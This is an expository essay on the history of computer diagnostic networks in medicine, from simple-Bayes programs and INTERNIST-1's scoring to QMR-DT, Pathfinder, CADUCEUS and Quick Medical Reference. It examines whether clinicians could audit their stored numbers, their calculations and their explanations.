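# Large diagnostic networks in medicine, from INTERNIST-1 to QMR-DT and Pathfinder, and whether clinicians could audit them

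## What a diagnostic network is and what it means to audit one

A diagnostic network is a computer model that links diseases to their findings. A finding is any symptom, physical sign, item of history or test result that a physician can record as present or absent. Each link has a number for how strongly the disease and the finding are associated. A program uses these numbers to produce a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, research groups in Pittsburgh, Stanford and Los Angeles built such models for much of internal medicine and for diseases of the lymph nodes. The largest included hundreds of diseases and thousands of findings.

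People chose the diseases in these models, wrote the lists of findings and set the numbers, and anyone with the files could look up any entry. Whether that access let a physician check a model's output is a harder question, and the answer depends on how the numbers combine.

### Bayes' rule with one finding, then two

Bayes' rule converts the probability of a finding given a disease into the probability of the disease given the finding. Suppose that 1,000 people come to a hospital with sudden abdominal pain and that 250 of them have appendicitis. Before anyone examines a patient, the chance of appendicitis is 25%. This is the prior probability. Suppose also that 80% of people with appendicitis are tender in the lower right abdomen, and 20% of the others are. Then 200 of the 250 appendicitis patients are tender, and so are 150 of the remaining 750. Of the 350 tender patients, 200 have appendicitis,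 so the posterior probability, the one that takes the finding into account, is 57%. With D for the disease and F for the finding:

$$P(D\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(F\mid D)\,P(D)+P(F\mid \text{not }D)\,P(\text{not }D)}=\frac{0.8\times 0.25}{0.8\times 0.25+0.2\times 0.75}\approx 0.57$$

The same calculation is easier with odds. The prior odds of appendicitis are 1 to 3. Tenderness is four times as common with appendicitis as without it, so the odds become 4 to 3, or a probability of 57%, as before. If 60% of appendicitis patients and 30% of the others also report loss of appetite, that finding is twice as common with the disease, so the odds double to 8 to 3 and the probability rises to 73%.

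The second multiplication is valid only if the two findings are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the patient has appendicitis, learning about one finding tells us nothing more about the other. Suppose instead that the second finding is pain on coughing, and that it occurs in exactly the same patients as the tenderness. It then adds no information, and the probability should stay at 57%. A program that assumes independence multiplies the odds by four a second time, reaching 16 to 3, and gives a probability of 84%.

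*Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991) gives bronchial adenocarcinoma, a lung cancer, as an example where the assumption holds. If a patient has only this disease, a biopsy that confirms it does not change how likely the patient is to cough up blood-streaked sputum, leaving aside any bleeding from the biopsy itself. The assumption fails for primary hyperparathyroidism, in which overactive glands raise the level of calcium in the blood. High calcium causes both muscle weakness and constipation, so a patient with the disease who is constipated is more likely to have high calcium, and therefore more likely to have muscle weakness.

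Severity causes a similar problem. In a patient with cirrhosis of the liver, slow blood clotting suggests an advanced case, and an advanced case makes other signs of liver damage more likely. If the model records cirrhosis only as present or absent, it cannot represent how advanced the case is.

### One disease per patient

A useful program has to compare many diseases, and the arithmetic is easy if each patient has exactly one disease from a fixed list. For each disease, the program multiplies the prior probability by the probability of every observed finding given that disease, so seven diseases need seven products. It then divides each product by the total so that the results add up to 100%. If patients may have any combination of diseases, every combination becomes a separate hypothesis. Seven diseases then give 128 hypotheses, and for the 534 diseases in the later Pittsburgh table, the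 number of hypotheses has 161 digits.

*Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) uses the name "simple Bayes" for a model that assumes the patient has only one disease and that findings are conditionally independent given that disease. It traces the model to a proposal for medical diagnosis that Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted published in 1959. Working programs followed within a few years. *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Warner, Toronto and Veasy, 1964) reported a program that was as accurate as an experienced specialist. In 1968 Gorry and Barnett, also working on congenital heart disease, had a program choose the next observation by calculating which one would help most if the diagnosis had to be made immediately afterward.

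The best known of the small programs came from Leeds, where the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues built one to diagnose acute abdominal pain. It chose among seven categories, including "non-specific" pain, which had no apparent cause. Hasman recounts in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the team took its probabilities from records of real patients. The team also tested whether different clinicians understood each item of history and examination in the same way, and dropped items when they differed too much.

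In a trial at Leeds in 1971, the program's top choice agreed with the final diagnosis in 279 of 304 patients, while the most senior clinician on each case was right in 242. Eight of the program's misses were patients with a condition that was not on its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. Better numbers could not have corrected those misses, because the one-disease arithmetic also assumes that the list is complete.

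Critics in the early 1970s doubted that such results would hold outside small, tidy problems. According to Heckerman and colleagues, one group found that a simple-Bayes program became markedly less accurate as it took in more findings, and attributed the decline to dependence among the findings. The makers of the Leeds program tried to extend it to gynaecological disorders and indigestion, an attempt Hasman describes as unsuccessful. Gammerman and Thatcher, who analysed hospital records of abdominal pain without assuming independence, noted in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms* that most programs still made that assumption.

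The single-disease assumption fit general medicine less well. Patients on an internal medicine ward often have several diseases at once, and a program limited to one diagnosis has to use it to explain all of a patient's findings.

### From ratings to networks

INTERNIST-1, begun at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s, covered all of internal medicine and allowed for several diseases in one patient. Jack Myers, a celebrated diagnostician who had just stepped down as chairman of medicine there, supplied the clinical knowledge, and the computer scientist Harry Pople wrote the diagnostic programs. Randolph Miller joined them in 1973 as a medical student. The system's basic unit was the disease profile, a list of the findings that can occur in one disease, each rated on short numerical scales. The program added up points where a Bayesian program would have multiplied probabilities.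 Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, counted more than 500 profiles and about 3,550 findings. Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a version for personal computers, followed in the mid-1980s.

Probability returned with the Bayesian network, usually called a belief network in papers of the period. In this graph, each node stands for something uncertain, such as a disease or a finding, and an arrow between two nodes usually means that the first directly influences the second. The arrows never form a loop. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of states of the nodes pointing to it, and a node with no incoming arrows has only a prior probability. Together, the arrows and tables determine the probability of every combination of diseases and findings.

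Simple Bayes is a small network of this kind, with one node for the disease and an arrow from it to each finding. In a more general network, the builder can choose which independence assumptions to make. For hyperparathyroidism, the builder can put a node for blood calcium between the disease and its two findings, which removes the double counting. A general network also allows a patient to have several diseases at once. It can lower the probability of one disease when another turns out to account for the same finding, an effect called "explaining away".

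These freedoms can make a network harder to build and slower to run. A finding with ten possible causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of those causes, unless the builder adopts a shortcut such as the noisy-OR rule, which needs only one number per cause. Computing exact posterior probabilities can also take so long that a program has to estimate them instead.

Researchers at Stanford and Pittsburgh turned the INTERNIST-1 profiles into a Bayesian network and published it in 1991 as QMR-DT ("DT" stands for "decision theoretic"). It had 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows, so the average finding had about ten possible causes. It left out some structure that a Bayesian network can represent. Shwe and colleagues knew that the calcium node belonged between hyperparathyroidism and its findings, but omitted it to keep the first version simple.

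Pathfinder, a joint project of Stanford and the University of Southern California that began in 1983, helped pathologists identify more than 60 diseases from lymph-node tissue under the microscope. It kept the assumption that each patient has only one disease, which was more justified for Pathfinder than for most such systems. Heckerman and colleagues point out that when two diseases occur together in the lymph nodes, they nearly always appear in different nodes or in different regions of the same node. Pathfinder's builders eventually relaxed a different assumption, that findings are independent.

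### Three checks, and why accuracy is not one of them

Auditing a diagnostic network means checking whether its stored numbers are right, whether its output follows from them, and whether a physician can see why a patient got a particular result. A network can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

Auditing a network's stored numbers means comparing each one with the world, which is harder for some numbers than for others. How often appendicitis causes tenderness is a fairly stable fact about the disease, and Heckerman and colleagues cite evidence that physicians find it more natural to judge the probability of a finding given a disease than the probability of a disease given a finding. The prior probability of a disease, however, depends on where the program is used. In the worked example, tenderness with loss of appetite gives a 73% probability of appendicitis at the hospital.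 At a clinic where 5% of patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis, the same findings should give 30%, but a program that still uses the hospital's prior will report 73%. Missing arrows also need checking, because leaving one out amounts to claiming that two things are independent.

An auditor also needs something to check the network against. The Leeds team had patient records. When it replaced the probabilities counted from those records with clinicians' estimates, the program did significantly worse, which is a reason for caution about any network that relies on judgement. The large networks had little else to rely on. Miller and colleagues wrote that the medical literature contained no true quantitative information for most diseases, and that their ratings were judgements made after reading what there was.

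As a safeguard, Myers insisted that a finding could enter a disease profile only if two separate groups had reported it from patients they had observed themselves (Miller, 2010, *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference*). A later reader can use that rule to check that a finding belongs in the profile, but it helps much less in deciding whether the rating beside the finding should be a 2 or a 3.

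Auditing **the calculation** means checking whether the program's output follows from its stored numbers, which are taken as given. This takes no medical knowledge. With seven diseases and a handful of findings, a person with a calculator can redo the whole calculation. When hundreds of diseases may occur in any combination, the calculation is too large to redo by hand, so the auditor needs a second program or a proof that the first program's method is sound. Passing this check doesn't show that the model is medically correct. The 84% in the coughing example is calculated correctly, but from a model that wrongly treats two findings as independent.

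A physician who doubts a diagnosis wants to know which findings made it more likely, which made it less likely, and why a rival disease ranked lower. For the appendicitis patient, the answer is that tenderness multiplied the odds by four and loss of appetite by two. The answer gets much longer when dozens of findings bear on hundreds of competing diseases, even though every number can be inspected. INTERNIST-1 could print any of its profiles on request, but its builders still listed its inability to explain its "thinking" among the faults to correct before clinical use. *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference* tested explanation software for Bayesian networks in anaesthesia. It treats explaining as presenting results in a way that gives the user more insight into how the system reached them, a standard that a printout of the probability tables does not meet.

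Measuring a program's accuracy is different from auditing it. An evaluator runs cases with known diagnoses and counts how often the program gets them right, without needing to see a profile or a probability. This count matters greatly to patients, but it can miss faults that an audit would find. Suppose one version of a program ranks appendicitis first at 57% and another ranks it first at 84%. An evaluator who scores only the top diagnosis will give both versions the same score, though a surgeon might operate at 84% and wait at 57%.

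Hasman reports a later study of the Leeds program, covering 16,737 patients in British hospitals, in which diagnostic accuracy rose from 45% to 65% with the program in use. But the program came with a structured form for recording the patient's history and examination, and filling it in also seemed to improve clinicians' diagnoses, probably because they collected more of the relevant facts. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the form rather than the stored probabilities, and we cannot tell how much from the accuracy figures alone.

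Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a program for acute abdominal pain on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases and an amended version in 56% to 62%, while clinicians were consistently right in 65%. Sutton concluded that systems built on Bayes' rule had no useful role in diagnosing the condition. The program's poor results have several possible causes, which these percentages can't distinguish. Hospitals with different referral habits see different mixes of disease, which makes priors borrowed from another hospital wrong. Hasman adds that clinicians in different places understood the same terms differently, enough to make the Leeds program potentially dangerous outside Leeds. The findings may also have been too far from independent. An auditor could begin to separate these causes by comparing the program's table,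 entry by entry, with the records of the hospital using it.

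## INTERNIST-1: ratings, scores and 19 difficult cases

By 1970 Jack Myers had decided that internal medicine was too large for any one person to know. He had also noticed that busy doctors often failed to think of the right diagnosis even when they knew the facts that pointed to it, particularly if the disease was unusual. A computer's memory could deal with the first problem, and he wondered whether a computer might also help with the second. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers writes that he knew no more about computers than the average layman and that Harry Pople knew nothing about medicine.

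Jack Myers taught Pople by working aloud through clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), difficult cases that journals publish with the diagnosis pathologists later established. At each step Myers explained what a piece of information meant and why it made him consider certain diseases, and Pople wrote programs to imitate him. People jokingly called the project "Jack in the box".

Pople's first program reasoned from anatomy and the mechanisms of disease, because Myers had used both in his explanations. It was very slow and got stuck in loops. Miller adds that its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and that it could not settle on an answer when a patient had two diseases or a finding unrelated to the rest. After about a year the team gave up on detailed mechanisms and mostly linked findings directly to diseases. INTERNIST-1 therefore recorded that jaundice occurs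 in alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking, but not how the hepatitis causes jaundice.

### Writing a disease profile

By 1982 the team had put 15 person-years into the knowledge base, the program's store of profiles and ratings. Medical students, residents and faculty members, many of them drawn by Myers's reputation, volunteered to write profiles. A volunteer chose a disease, read the textbooks and then 50 to 250 journal articles, and listed the findings. This usually took two to four weeks of full-time work. Myers then led a seminar where participants reviewed the draft, compared it with the profiles of similar diseases and looked for gaps. The average profile had 85 findings.

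As soon as a profile was in the computer, Myers tested it, first on a textbook case of the disease and later on harder published cases. When the program missed a well-documented diagnosis, he performed what Miller calls an "autopsy on the system" to see whether a gap in the knowledge base had caused the error. He changed a profile only if the medical literature supported the change. This rule kept him from adjusting ratings just to make the test cases come out right, which would have made the profiles worse descriptions of the diseases.

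Each line of a profile has a finding and two ratings. These are 8 of the lines for alcoholic hepatitis:

| Finding | Evoking strength | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mallory bodies (clumps of protein in liver cells) on biopsy | 3 | 3 |
| Neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) in the periportal area on biopsy | 3 | 5 |
| Spider angiomata (small spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin) | 2 | 3 |
| History of chronic alcoholism | 2 | 4 |
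| Raised conjugated bilirubin in the blood | 2 | 4 |
| Bilirubin in the urine | 2 | 4 |
| Jaundice | 1 | 3 |
| Fever | 0 | 4 |

The evoking strength rates how strongly a physician who sees the finding should suspect the disease. A 0 means the finding is too common to help. At 1 the disease is a rare cause of the finding, at 2 it causes a substantial minority of instances, at 3 it is the most common cause, and at 4 it is the overwhelming cause. A 5 means the finding is pathognomonic, so it settles the diagnosis by itself. No finding in the alcoholic hepatitis profile has an evoking strength above 3, and the only ones that reach 3 come from a liver biopsy.

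The frequency rating instead describes how often patients with the disease have the finding. A 1 means they rarely do, a 3 that about half do, and a 5 that essentially all do. The two ratings can differ widely. Most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have a fever, so fever has a frequency of 4, but so many other diseases cause fever that it gives no particular reason to suspect alcoholic hepatitis.

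Each finding also has a third rating, import, which is the same for every disease. It measures how important it is to explain the finding, from 1 for a finding that a physician can easily disregard to 5 for one that one of the final diagnoses must account for. Myers gives loss of appetite as an example of a 1 and a massively enlarged spleen as an example of a 5.

A physician can read all this, and argue with it, without any training in computing. For instance, a physician might ask why chronic alcoholism has a frequency of only 4 in a disease that alcohol causes by definition. The rating may be 4 because the entry refers to the history the physician obtained, and patients don't always admit to drinking. That explanation seems sensible, but it is a guess, because profiles didn't record the reasoning behind their ratings.

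The ratings rested on different kinds of evidence. Miller describes the frequencies as firmly based on published reports of how many patients with a disease had the finding, but Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, calls them largely subjective because those reports varied so much. Evoking strengths came mainly from Myers and other senior clinicians. These strengths are harder to judge, because rating how strongly jaundice suggests alcoholic hepatitis means weighing that disease against every other cause of jaundice. Once about half of the knowledge base was in place, the team could at least compare a new rating with those it had already given other diseases for the same finding.

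It was unclear what an evoking strength measured. In *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base*, Heckerman and Miller considered two ways to read it as a probability, one based on its definition and the other on how the program used it in scoring, and ran an experiment to test whether either was valid. An auditor would need to know what the ratings measured before comparing them with hospital records.

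There is some evidence that the method for writing profiles was repeatable. Miller describes a later study in which Nunzia Giuse and colleagues gave clinical experts at seven sites the same 109 articles and asked each to write a profile of perinephric abscess, a pocket of pus around the kidney. The profiles were very similar, although experts who read the same articles could also share the articles' errors. These experts worked with an editing program, in use since 1988, that stored the sources for each entry and figures such as "15/31 cases", whereas contributors to the original INTERNIST-1 had worked on handwritten spreadsheets.

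### From ratings to a score

A consultation began with the user typing in the patient's findings, both those present and those known to be absent. The wording had to match the program's vocabulary exactly, as in ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT. The program then made a master list of every disease whose profile included at least one of the findings present. For each disease, it sorted findings into four groups: those present and in the profile, which the disease could explain; those in the profile but known to be absent; those present but not in the profile; and those in the profile about which it had no information. It used the last group to choose its questions.

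The program then converted the ratings into points:

| Rating | Evoking strength: points gained if the disease explains the finding | Frequency: points lost if the finding is absent | Import: points lost if the disease does not explain the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

The points roughly double with each step because, as Pople explains, the designers wanted two findings with an evoking strength of 4 to count as much as one with a 5, and two 3s as much as one 4. A disease's score was the total:

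$$\text{score}=\sum_{\text{explained}}E\;-\sum_{\text{expected but absent}}F\;-\sum_{\text{unexplained}}I\;+\;20L$$

Here E, F and I are the points from the table. L is the frequency rating, from 1 to 5, on the link between the disease and a related one. It applies only if the program has already diagnosed the related disease in the same patient.

Take an invented patient who has jaundice, spider angiomata and Mallory bodies, who has no fever, and who has one other finding, of import 3, that is missing from the alcoholic hepatitis profile. Jaundice earns the disease 4 points, the angiomata 10 and the Mallory bodies 20. The absent fever costs 15 points and the unexplained finding costs 10:

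$$4+10+20-15-10=9$$

If the patient did have a fever, the score would be 25. The program would add only 1 point, because fever is so nonspecific, but would no longer subtract 15 for its absence. Physicians also treat the absence of such a finding as a reason to doubt the disease, even though its presence does little to suggest it.

The sum also shows how much a missing entry matters. Suppose the unexplained finding does occur in alcoholic hepatitis, with an evoking strength of 2, but the volunteer who wrote the profile left it out. Adding it would remove the 10-point penalty and earn 10 points, raising the score from 9 to 29. Myers considered omissions especially troublesome because the program treated any unlisted finding as one that the disease never causes. A reader checking a profile line by line is much less likely to notice a missing entry than a wrong one. The team found many omissions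 only by running cases.

The scoring had a bias that correcting any single rating would not remove. Conjugated bilirubin is a form of the yellow pigment that causes jaundice, and people with too much of it in the blood usually also have bilirubin in the urine. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that the program counted these two findings as separate evidence. Each earns 10 points in the alcoholic hepatitis profile, so together they count for as much as Mallory bodies seen under a microscope. According to Miller and colleagues, this double counting made INTERNIST-1 favour the most common explanation too heavily.

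Evoking strengths probably added to that tendency. Pople notes that they tend to reflect how common each disease is. Bayes' rule uses the prior probability once, but INTERNIST-1 added up an evoking strength for every finding, so it could count a disease's prevalence repeatedly.

Diseases with long profiles also had an advantage. Myers recalls that diseases affecting the whole body tended to rank above diseases of a single organ because they had more findings to match. The team responded by dividing the whole-body diseases into parts. Lupus nephritis, the kidney disease that lupus causes, got its own profile and competed with other kidney diseases, and a special link joined it to lupus.

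### Choosing between diseases

Ranking diseases by score did not settle the diagnosis, because the second disease on the list might be a rival to the first or a disease the patient also had. INTERNIST-1 distinguished these cases by comparing the findings that each disease left unexplained. If every finding left unexplained by one disease was also left unexplained by the other, the two were competitors. Otherwise, the patient might have both.

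Suppose a patient has jaundice, dark urine, spider angiomata and chest pain. Liver disease A explains everything except the chest pain. Liver disease B explains only the jaundice and dark urine. Because B explains nothing that A doesn't, the program treats them as competitors. A lung disease that explains only the chest pain is not a competitor, because A leaves that symptom unexplained, so the program can consider it after diagnosing the liver disease.

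The rule used no information about organs, yet it usually produced groups that made medical sense. The team had first tried to group diseases with a fixed classification, which failed because many diseases belong in more than one category. Infectious mononucleosis, for example, is an infection of both the liver and the lymph nodes.

But a single entry in a disease profile could also change the rule's result. Suppose someone adds chest pain to the profile of disease B. Disease B now leaves only the angiomata unexplained and disease A leaves only the chest pain, so they no longer count as competitors, even though B explains more of the patient's findings than before. If A has the top score and no other competitor, the program diagnoses it at once.

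When there were competitors, the leading disease had to be at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one, whatever the size of its own score. The designers chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a pathognomonic finding. Pople reports a test by Sherman, who compared this kind of rule with one that accepts any disease whose score passes a fixed threshold. Both programs used the same knowledge base of birth defects, not INTERNIST-1's. The rule based on the lead gave the correct diagnosis in 34 of 35 cases and no diagnosis in the remaining case. The threshold rule was correct in 30 cases and wrong in two, though the differences in errors and in undiagnosed cases were not statistically significant.

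If no disease had a sufficient lead, the program asked questions, and the scores determined what kind:

- With the nearest competitor 46 to 89 points behind, it asked about findings with high evoking strengths for the leading disease, in the hope of confirming it.
- With two to four diseases within 45 points of the leader, it looked for findings that would separate their scores.
- With five or more that close, it asked about findings that the candidates nearly always cause, since each "no" might eliminate one.

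INTERNIST-1 prompted the user for findings from the history and physical examination before laboratory results, and left expensive or dangerous tests for last. After each small group of answers, it rescored and regrouped all the diseases. Once it reached a diagnosis, it set aside every finding in that disease's profile and repeated the process with the rest. It stopped when no remaining finding had an import above 2. If it ran out of questions while several diseases were still candidates, it printed them in order of score without choosing one.

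Miller and colleagues printed an abridged transcript for a woman over 55 with liver disease. The input listed 50 findings as present and 15 as absent. The program narrowed the diagnosis to chronic active hepatitis or primary biliary cirrhosis, asked about her cholesterol, skin, blood cells and kidneys, and chose the hepatitis. It then diagnosed fluid in the abdomen, followed by hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. The program added a bonus to the score for encephalopathy because hepatitis was linked to it.

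Anyone who doubted that hepatitis had scored higher than cirrhosis could check the result using the two profiles, the import ratings and the table of points. Redoing the entire consultation would mean scoring every disease on the master list after every group of answers. This would be tedious but would require only addition. INTERNIST-1 therefore passes the second kind of audit, the check of the calculation, better than most systems of its size.

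However, the check shows less than it would for a Bayesian program. A correct Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the model implies, but a score of 9 or a lead of 90 does not correspond to a probability. An auditor could confirm that the program had followed its rules but had no theory for testing the rules themselves.

The program also made an exception to the 90-point rule. If it was trying to confirm a leading disease and ran out of useful questions, it gave the diagnosis anyway. It reached hepatic encephalopathy this way in the transcript, after the user answered that no spinal fluid was available. The printed lines for this diagnosis and for hepatitis both began with the word CONCLUDE. The transcript lists the findings that each diagnosis did and did not explain, but it gives no scores. Even the program's developers could write only that it was "likely" that the program had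 been close to concluding hepatitis before it asked any questions.

### The 1982 evaluation

Miller and colleagues first tested the program systematically on clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) from the Massachusetts General Hospital, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used cases from 1969, a year they had not used while developing the program, and did not change the knowledge base during the test. They first read the final diagnoses of 42 consecutive cases and dropped any case with a major diagnosis missing from the knowledge base, which left 19. This was about what they expected, because they estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75% coverage, there is a 42% chance that the knowledge base includes all the major diagnoses of a patient who has three.

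The 19 patients had a total of 43 major diagnoses. The team compared the program with the hospital's own clinicians and with the case discussants, the physicians who analyse each case for the journal before hearing the pathologist's answer. The program also received only the published findings that preceded that answer. A diagnosis was "definitive" if the program or physician stated it outright and "tentative" if it came first on an unresolved list. A correct diagnosis ranked second on such a list counted as a miss.

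| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct definitive diagnoses | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct tentative diagnoses | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed diagnoses | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Incorrect definitive diagnoses | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Incorrect tentative diagnoses | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Counting both kinds of correct diagnosis, the program found 25 of the 43, the clinicians 28 and the discussants 35. The program made 22 definitive diagnoses, fewer than the clinicians' 31 or the discussants' 40, and 77% of them were correct, compared with 74% of the clinicians' and 73% of the discussants'. Most of its errors came in cases that physicians also got wrong. In 11 of its 18 misses, the clinicians or the discussant or both also missed the diagnosis, and in four of its five incorrect definitive diagnoses the discussant was also wrong.

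This is an impressive result for a program that did little more than add up points, but the conditions favoured it. Of the 42 cases, the team excluded the 23 in which at least one major diagnosis was missing from the knowledge base. A doctor with an undiagnosed patient could not make that exclusion. Project members also knew the final diagnoses before anyone entered a case, so hindsight may have influenced the choice of which of 3,550 terms to enter. And 19 cases are too few to say much about a difference of three diagnoses between the program and the clinicians. Miller and colleagues wrote that the test was not meant to validate the program for clinical use, and that the program was not yet reliable enough for that.

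### Findings credited to the wrong cause

The team also traced some of the program's failures to its knowledge base, which had missing and incorrect entries and could not represent anatomy or the severity of an illness. Other failures came from the program itself, which could not reason about time or assess a complicated case as a whole, and sometimes made scoring errors. The most serious fault, attributing a finding to the wrong cause, occurred six times.

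One of these involved a patient with hepatic encephalopathy and hypokalemia, or low blood potassium. Low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy, so physicians see it in patients with the condition, and the profile included it. But a profile did not separate what leads to a disease from what the disease causes. Once the program had diagnosed encephalopathy, it treated the low potassium as explained and stopped considering it. A physician would have asked what had lowered the potassium.

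Neither of the first two kinds of audit would have caught this. The association between low potassium and encephalopathy is real, so a reviewer who checked the profile against the literature could well have approved the entry. The program also followed its own rules correctly. The mistake was in the reason, because the program treated a contributing cause of the disease as one of its effects. A physician who read the list of explained findings might have noticed, but only if they already knew how potassium and encephalopathy are related.

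Pople gives an example in which the causal link is in the right direction but an intermediate step is missing. Portal hypertension, high pressure in the vein that supplies the liver, can produce swollen veins in the oesophagus, which may bleed and make the patient vomit blood. INTERNIST-1's profile of one form of the condition listed the swollen veins and the vomiting of blood as separate findings. The program could therefore use portal hypertension to explain the vomiting of blood in a patient whose oesophageal veins were normal. Nothing would then prompt it to look for another source of bleeding, such as an ulcer.

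These errors were hard to repair during a consultation because the program could not withdraw a diagnosis, whatever evidence came later. A wrong diagnosis also affected later ones, because the program added bonus points to diseases linked to it. In the alcoholic hepatitis profile, the link to one form of cirrhosis has a frequency of 3. Once the program had diagnosed the hepatitis, even wrongly, that cirrhosis received a bonus of 60 points, as much as three findings with an evoking strength of 3.

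INTERNIST-1 could not reason about anatomy or time, and these two limitations caused different errors. In one of the 19 cases, a mass was pressing on the patient's stomach. The program could not determine whether it came from the liver or the pancreas, and diagnosed a liver tumour in a patient who had pancreatitis. Miller illustrates the problem with time by comparing two patients. One has appendicitis, with pain that starts around the navel and moves to the lower right within hours. The other has had pain at the lower right for a long time from Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, and later develops pain around the navel. The program's information about the two would be identical apart from one entry for acute or chronic pain.

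Miller and colleagues called their program's handling of explanation "shallow". They held that a diagnosis needs a justification based on causes and consistent with medical knowledge, and INTERNIST-1 could show only that a finding was in a disease's profile. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, went further and wrote that programs of this type could not explain to a physician how they had reached their conclusions. That claim is too strong if an account of the points counts as an explanation. Students using the system often wanted to know why it had asked them a particular question, and Myers says they could look up a simple, partly numerical reason in the knowledge base. The criticism is fair if the physician wants a causal explanation, such as why this patient's potassium is low.

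### CADUCEUS

Pople designed a successor, CADUCEUS, to restore the mechanisms that the team had removed in the early 1970s. Its central structure was a network of causes, with intermediate states between diseases and findings. Bleeding from the oesophagus, for instance, would come between portal hypertension and the vomiting of blood. If an examination found no swollen veins, the program would reject that explanation and everything that depended on it. A disease could also belong to several categories at once. The first program had been unable to search every causal path, so CADUCEUS would use shortcuts through the network to find a unifying diagnosis.

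Pople also wanted the program to keep several interpretations of a case open and show the physician what fitted each one and what did not. Physicians would be able to enter an interpretation of their own and ask the program to criticise it. The project's grant abstract, reposted by Grantome, described plans to evaluate the system's explanations as well as its accuracy, and stated the goal of releasing it to medical practitioners.

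The network was difficult to fill because published reports had no common way of describing how a disease develops over time or how severe it is, and few described either. According to Miller, Myers eventually said that he had already spent ten years on the INTERNIST-1 profiles and did not have another hundred left for the new ones. The project split in the mid-1980s. Pople continued with CADUCEUS, while Myers and Miller built Quick Medical Reference around the existing profiles. Other researchers later tested Quick Medical Reference with practising physicians.

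Wolfram's *An Appraisal of INTERNIST-I* (1994) judged the knowledge base to be the project's major result. Shwe and colleagues also built on it, converting its ratings into probabilities for QMR-DT. Both successors inherited the profiles largely as the Pittsburgh team had written them, with causes and effects still in the same list.

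## Quick Medical Reference: what physicians did with the system

An INTERNIST-1 consultation took a physician 60 to 90 minutes, and only people with an account on a grant-funded computer at Stanford could run one. Miller recalls that the Pittsburgh team also came to doubt that many physicians needed a program to work up a whole case. Most clinicians keep some diagnostic ability when a case is difficult, and a quick answer about part of the problem might help them more than a full workup.

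Quick Medical Reference (QMR) grew out of Miller's monthly task of printing several hundred pages of the knowledge base for Myers to consult. When IBM's personal computer appeared, Miller wrote programs that let Myers sort and read the same material on a screen. He added diagnostic functions as the machines became more powerful, and from 1985 Fred Masarie, a physician who had given up surgical training to work on the project, shared the programming. QMR kept INTERNIST-1's profiles and ratings but answered in seconds or a few minutes.

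### From textbook to consultant

QMR's simplest use was as an electronic textbook. A physician could ask for the most common findings in a disease, the findings that best confirmed suspected lupus, or the diseases that most resembled gout. To answer, the program only had to look up the relevant entries and sort them.

At the next level, QMR combined entries to find the disease, or set of related diseases, that best fitted a few findings that worried the physician. In Miller's example, the findings were fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and mild anaemia. QMR returned 135 ranked possibilities. The first was subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining and valves. Further down were acute lymphocytic leukaemia and a combination of rheumatoid arthritis with two of its complications.

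The physician could also propose a diagnosis and have QMR critique it. The program then listed the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that the patient lacked, and the unknown findings most worth checking next. Another function listed the signs of a disease's complications, such as those of diabetes in the eyes, kidneys and heart. For teaching, QMR could generate fictional patients for trainees to diagnose.

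The third level was a full consultation like INTERNIST-1's. Richard Bankowitz and colleagues at Pittsburgh used QMR to run a diagnostic consultation service in general medicine. They evaluated the service prospectively in 1989, and also studied how it affected junior doctors' diagnostic strategy.

### The argument against the "Greek Oracle"

In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) explained why they had moved away from the "oracle" model, in which a program took in a case and gave a diagnosis that the physician was supposed to accept. They believed that early developers had been too ambitious in adopting this model, and that it had helped keep diagnostic programs out of general use. This was partly a criticism of their own work on INTERNIST-1. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes the replacement as more interactive and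 under the user's control.

One argument for that change is that physicians have information the program lacks. They learn how an illness developed and how it has affected the patient's life, and they sometimes try a treatment to see whether the patient responds. Little of this fits into a list of standard terms, even one that eventually reached 5,000 findings. Miller therefore regards the clinician as the most important component of computer-assisted diagnosis, and the program as an adjunct.

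This makes the physician responsible for checking the program's suggestions, and the endocarditis example shows how much checking might be needed. A patient with those four findings has one, or perhaps a few, of the 135 possibilities, and the physician has to dismiss the rest. The program is also most useful when it suggests a disease the physician had not thought of, which will often be one the physician knows little about.

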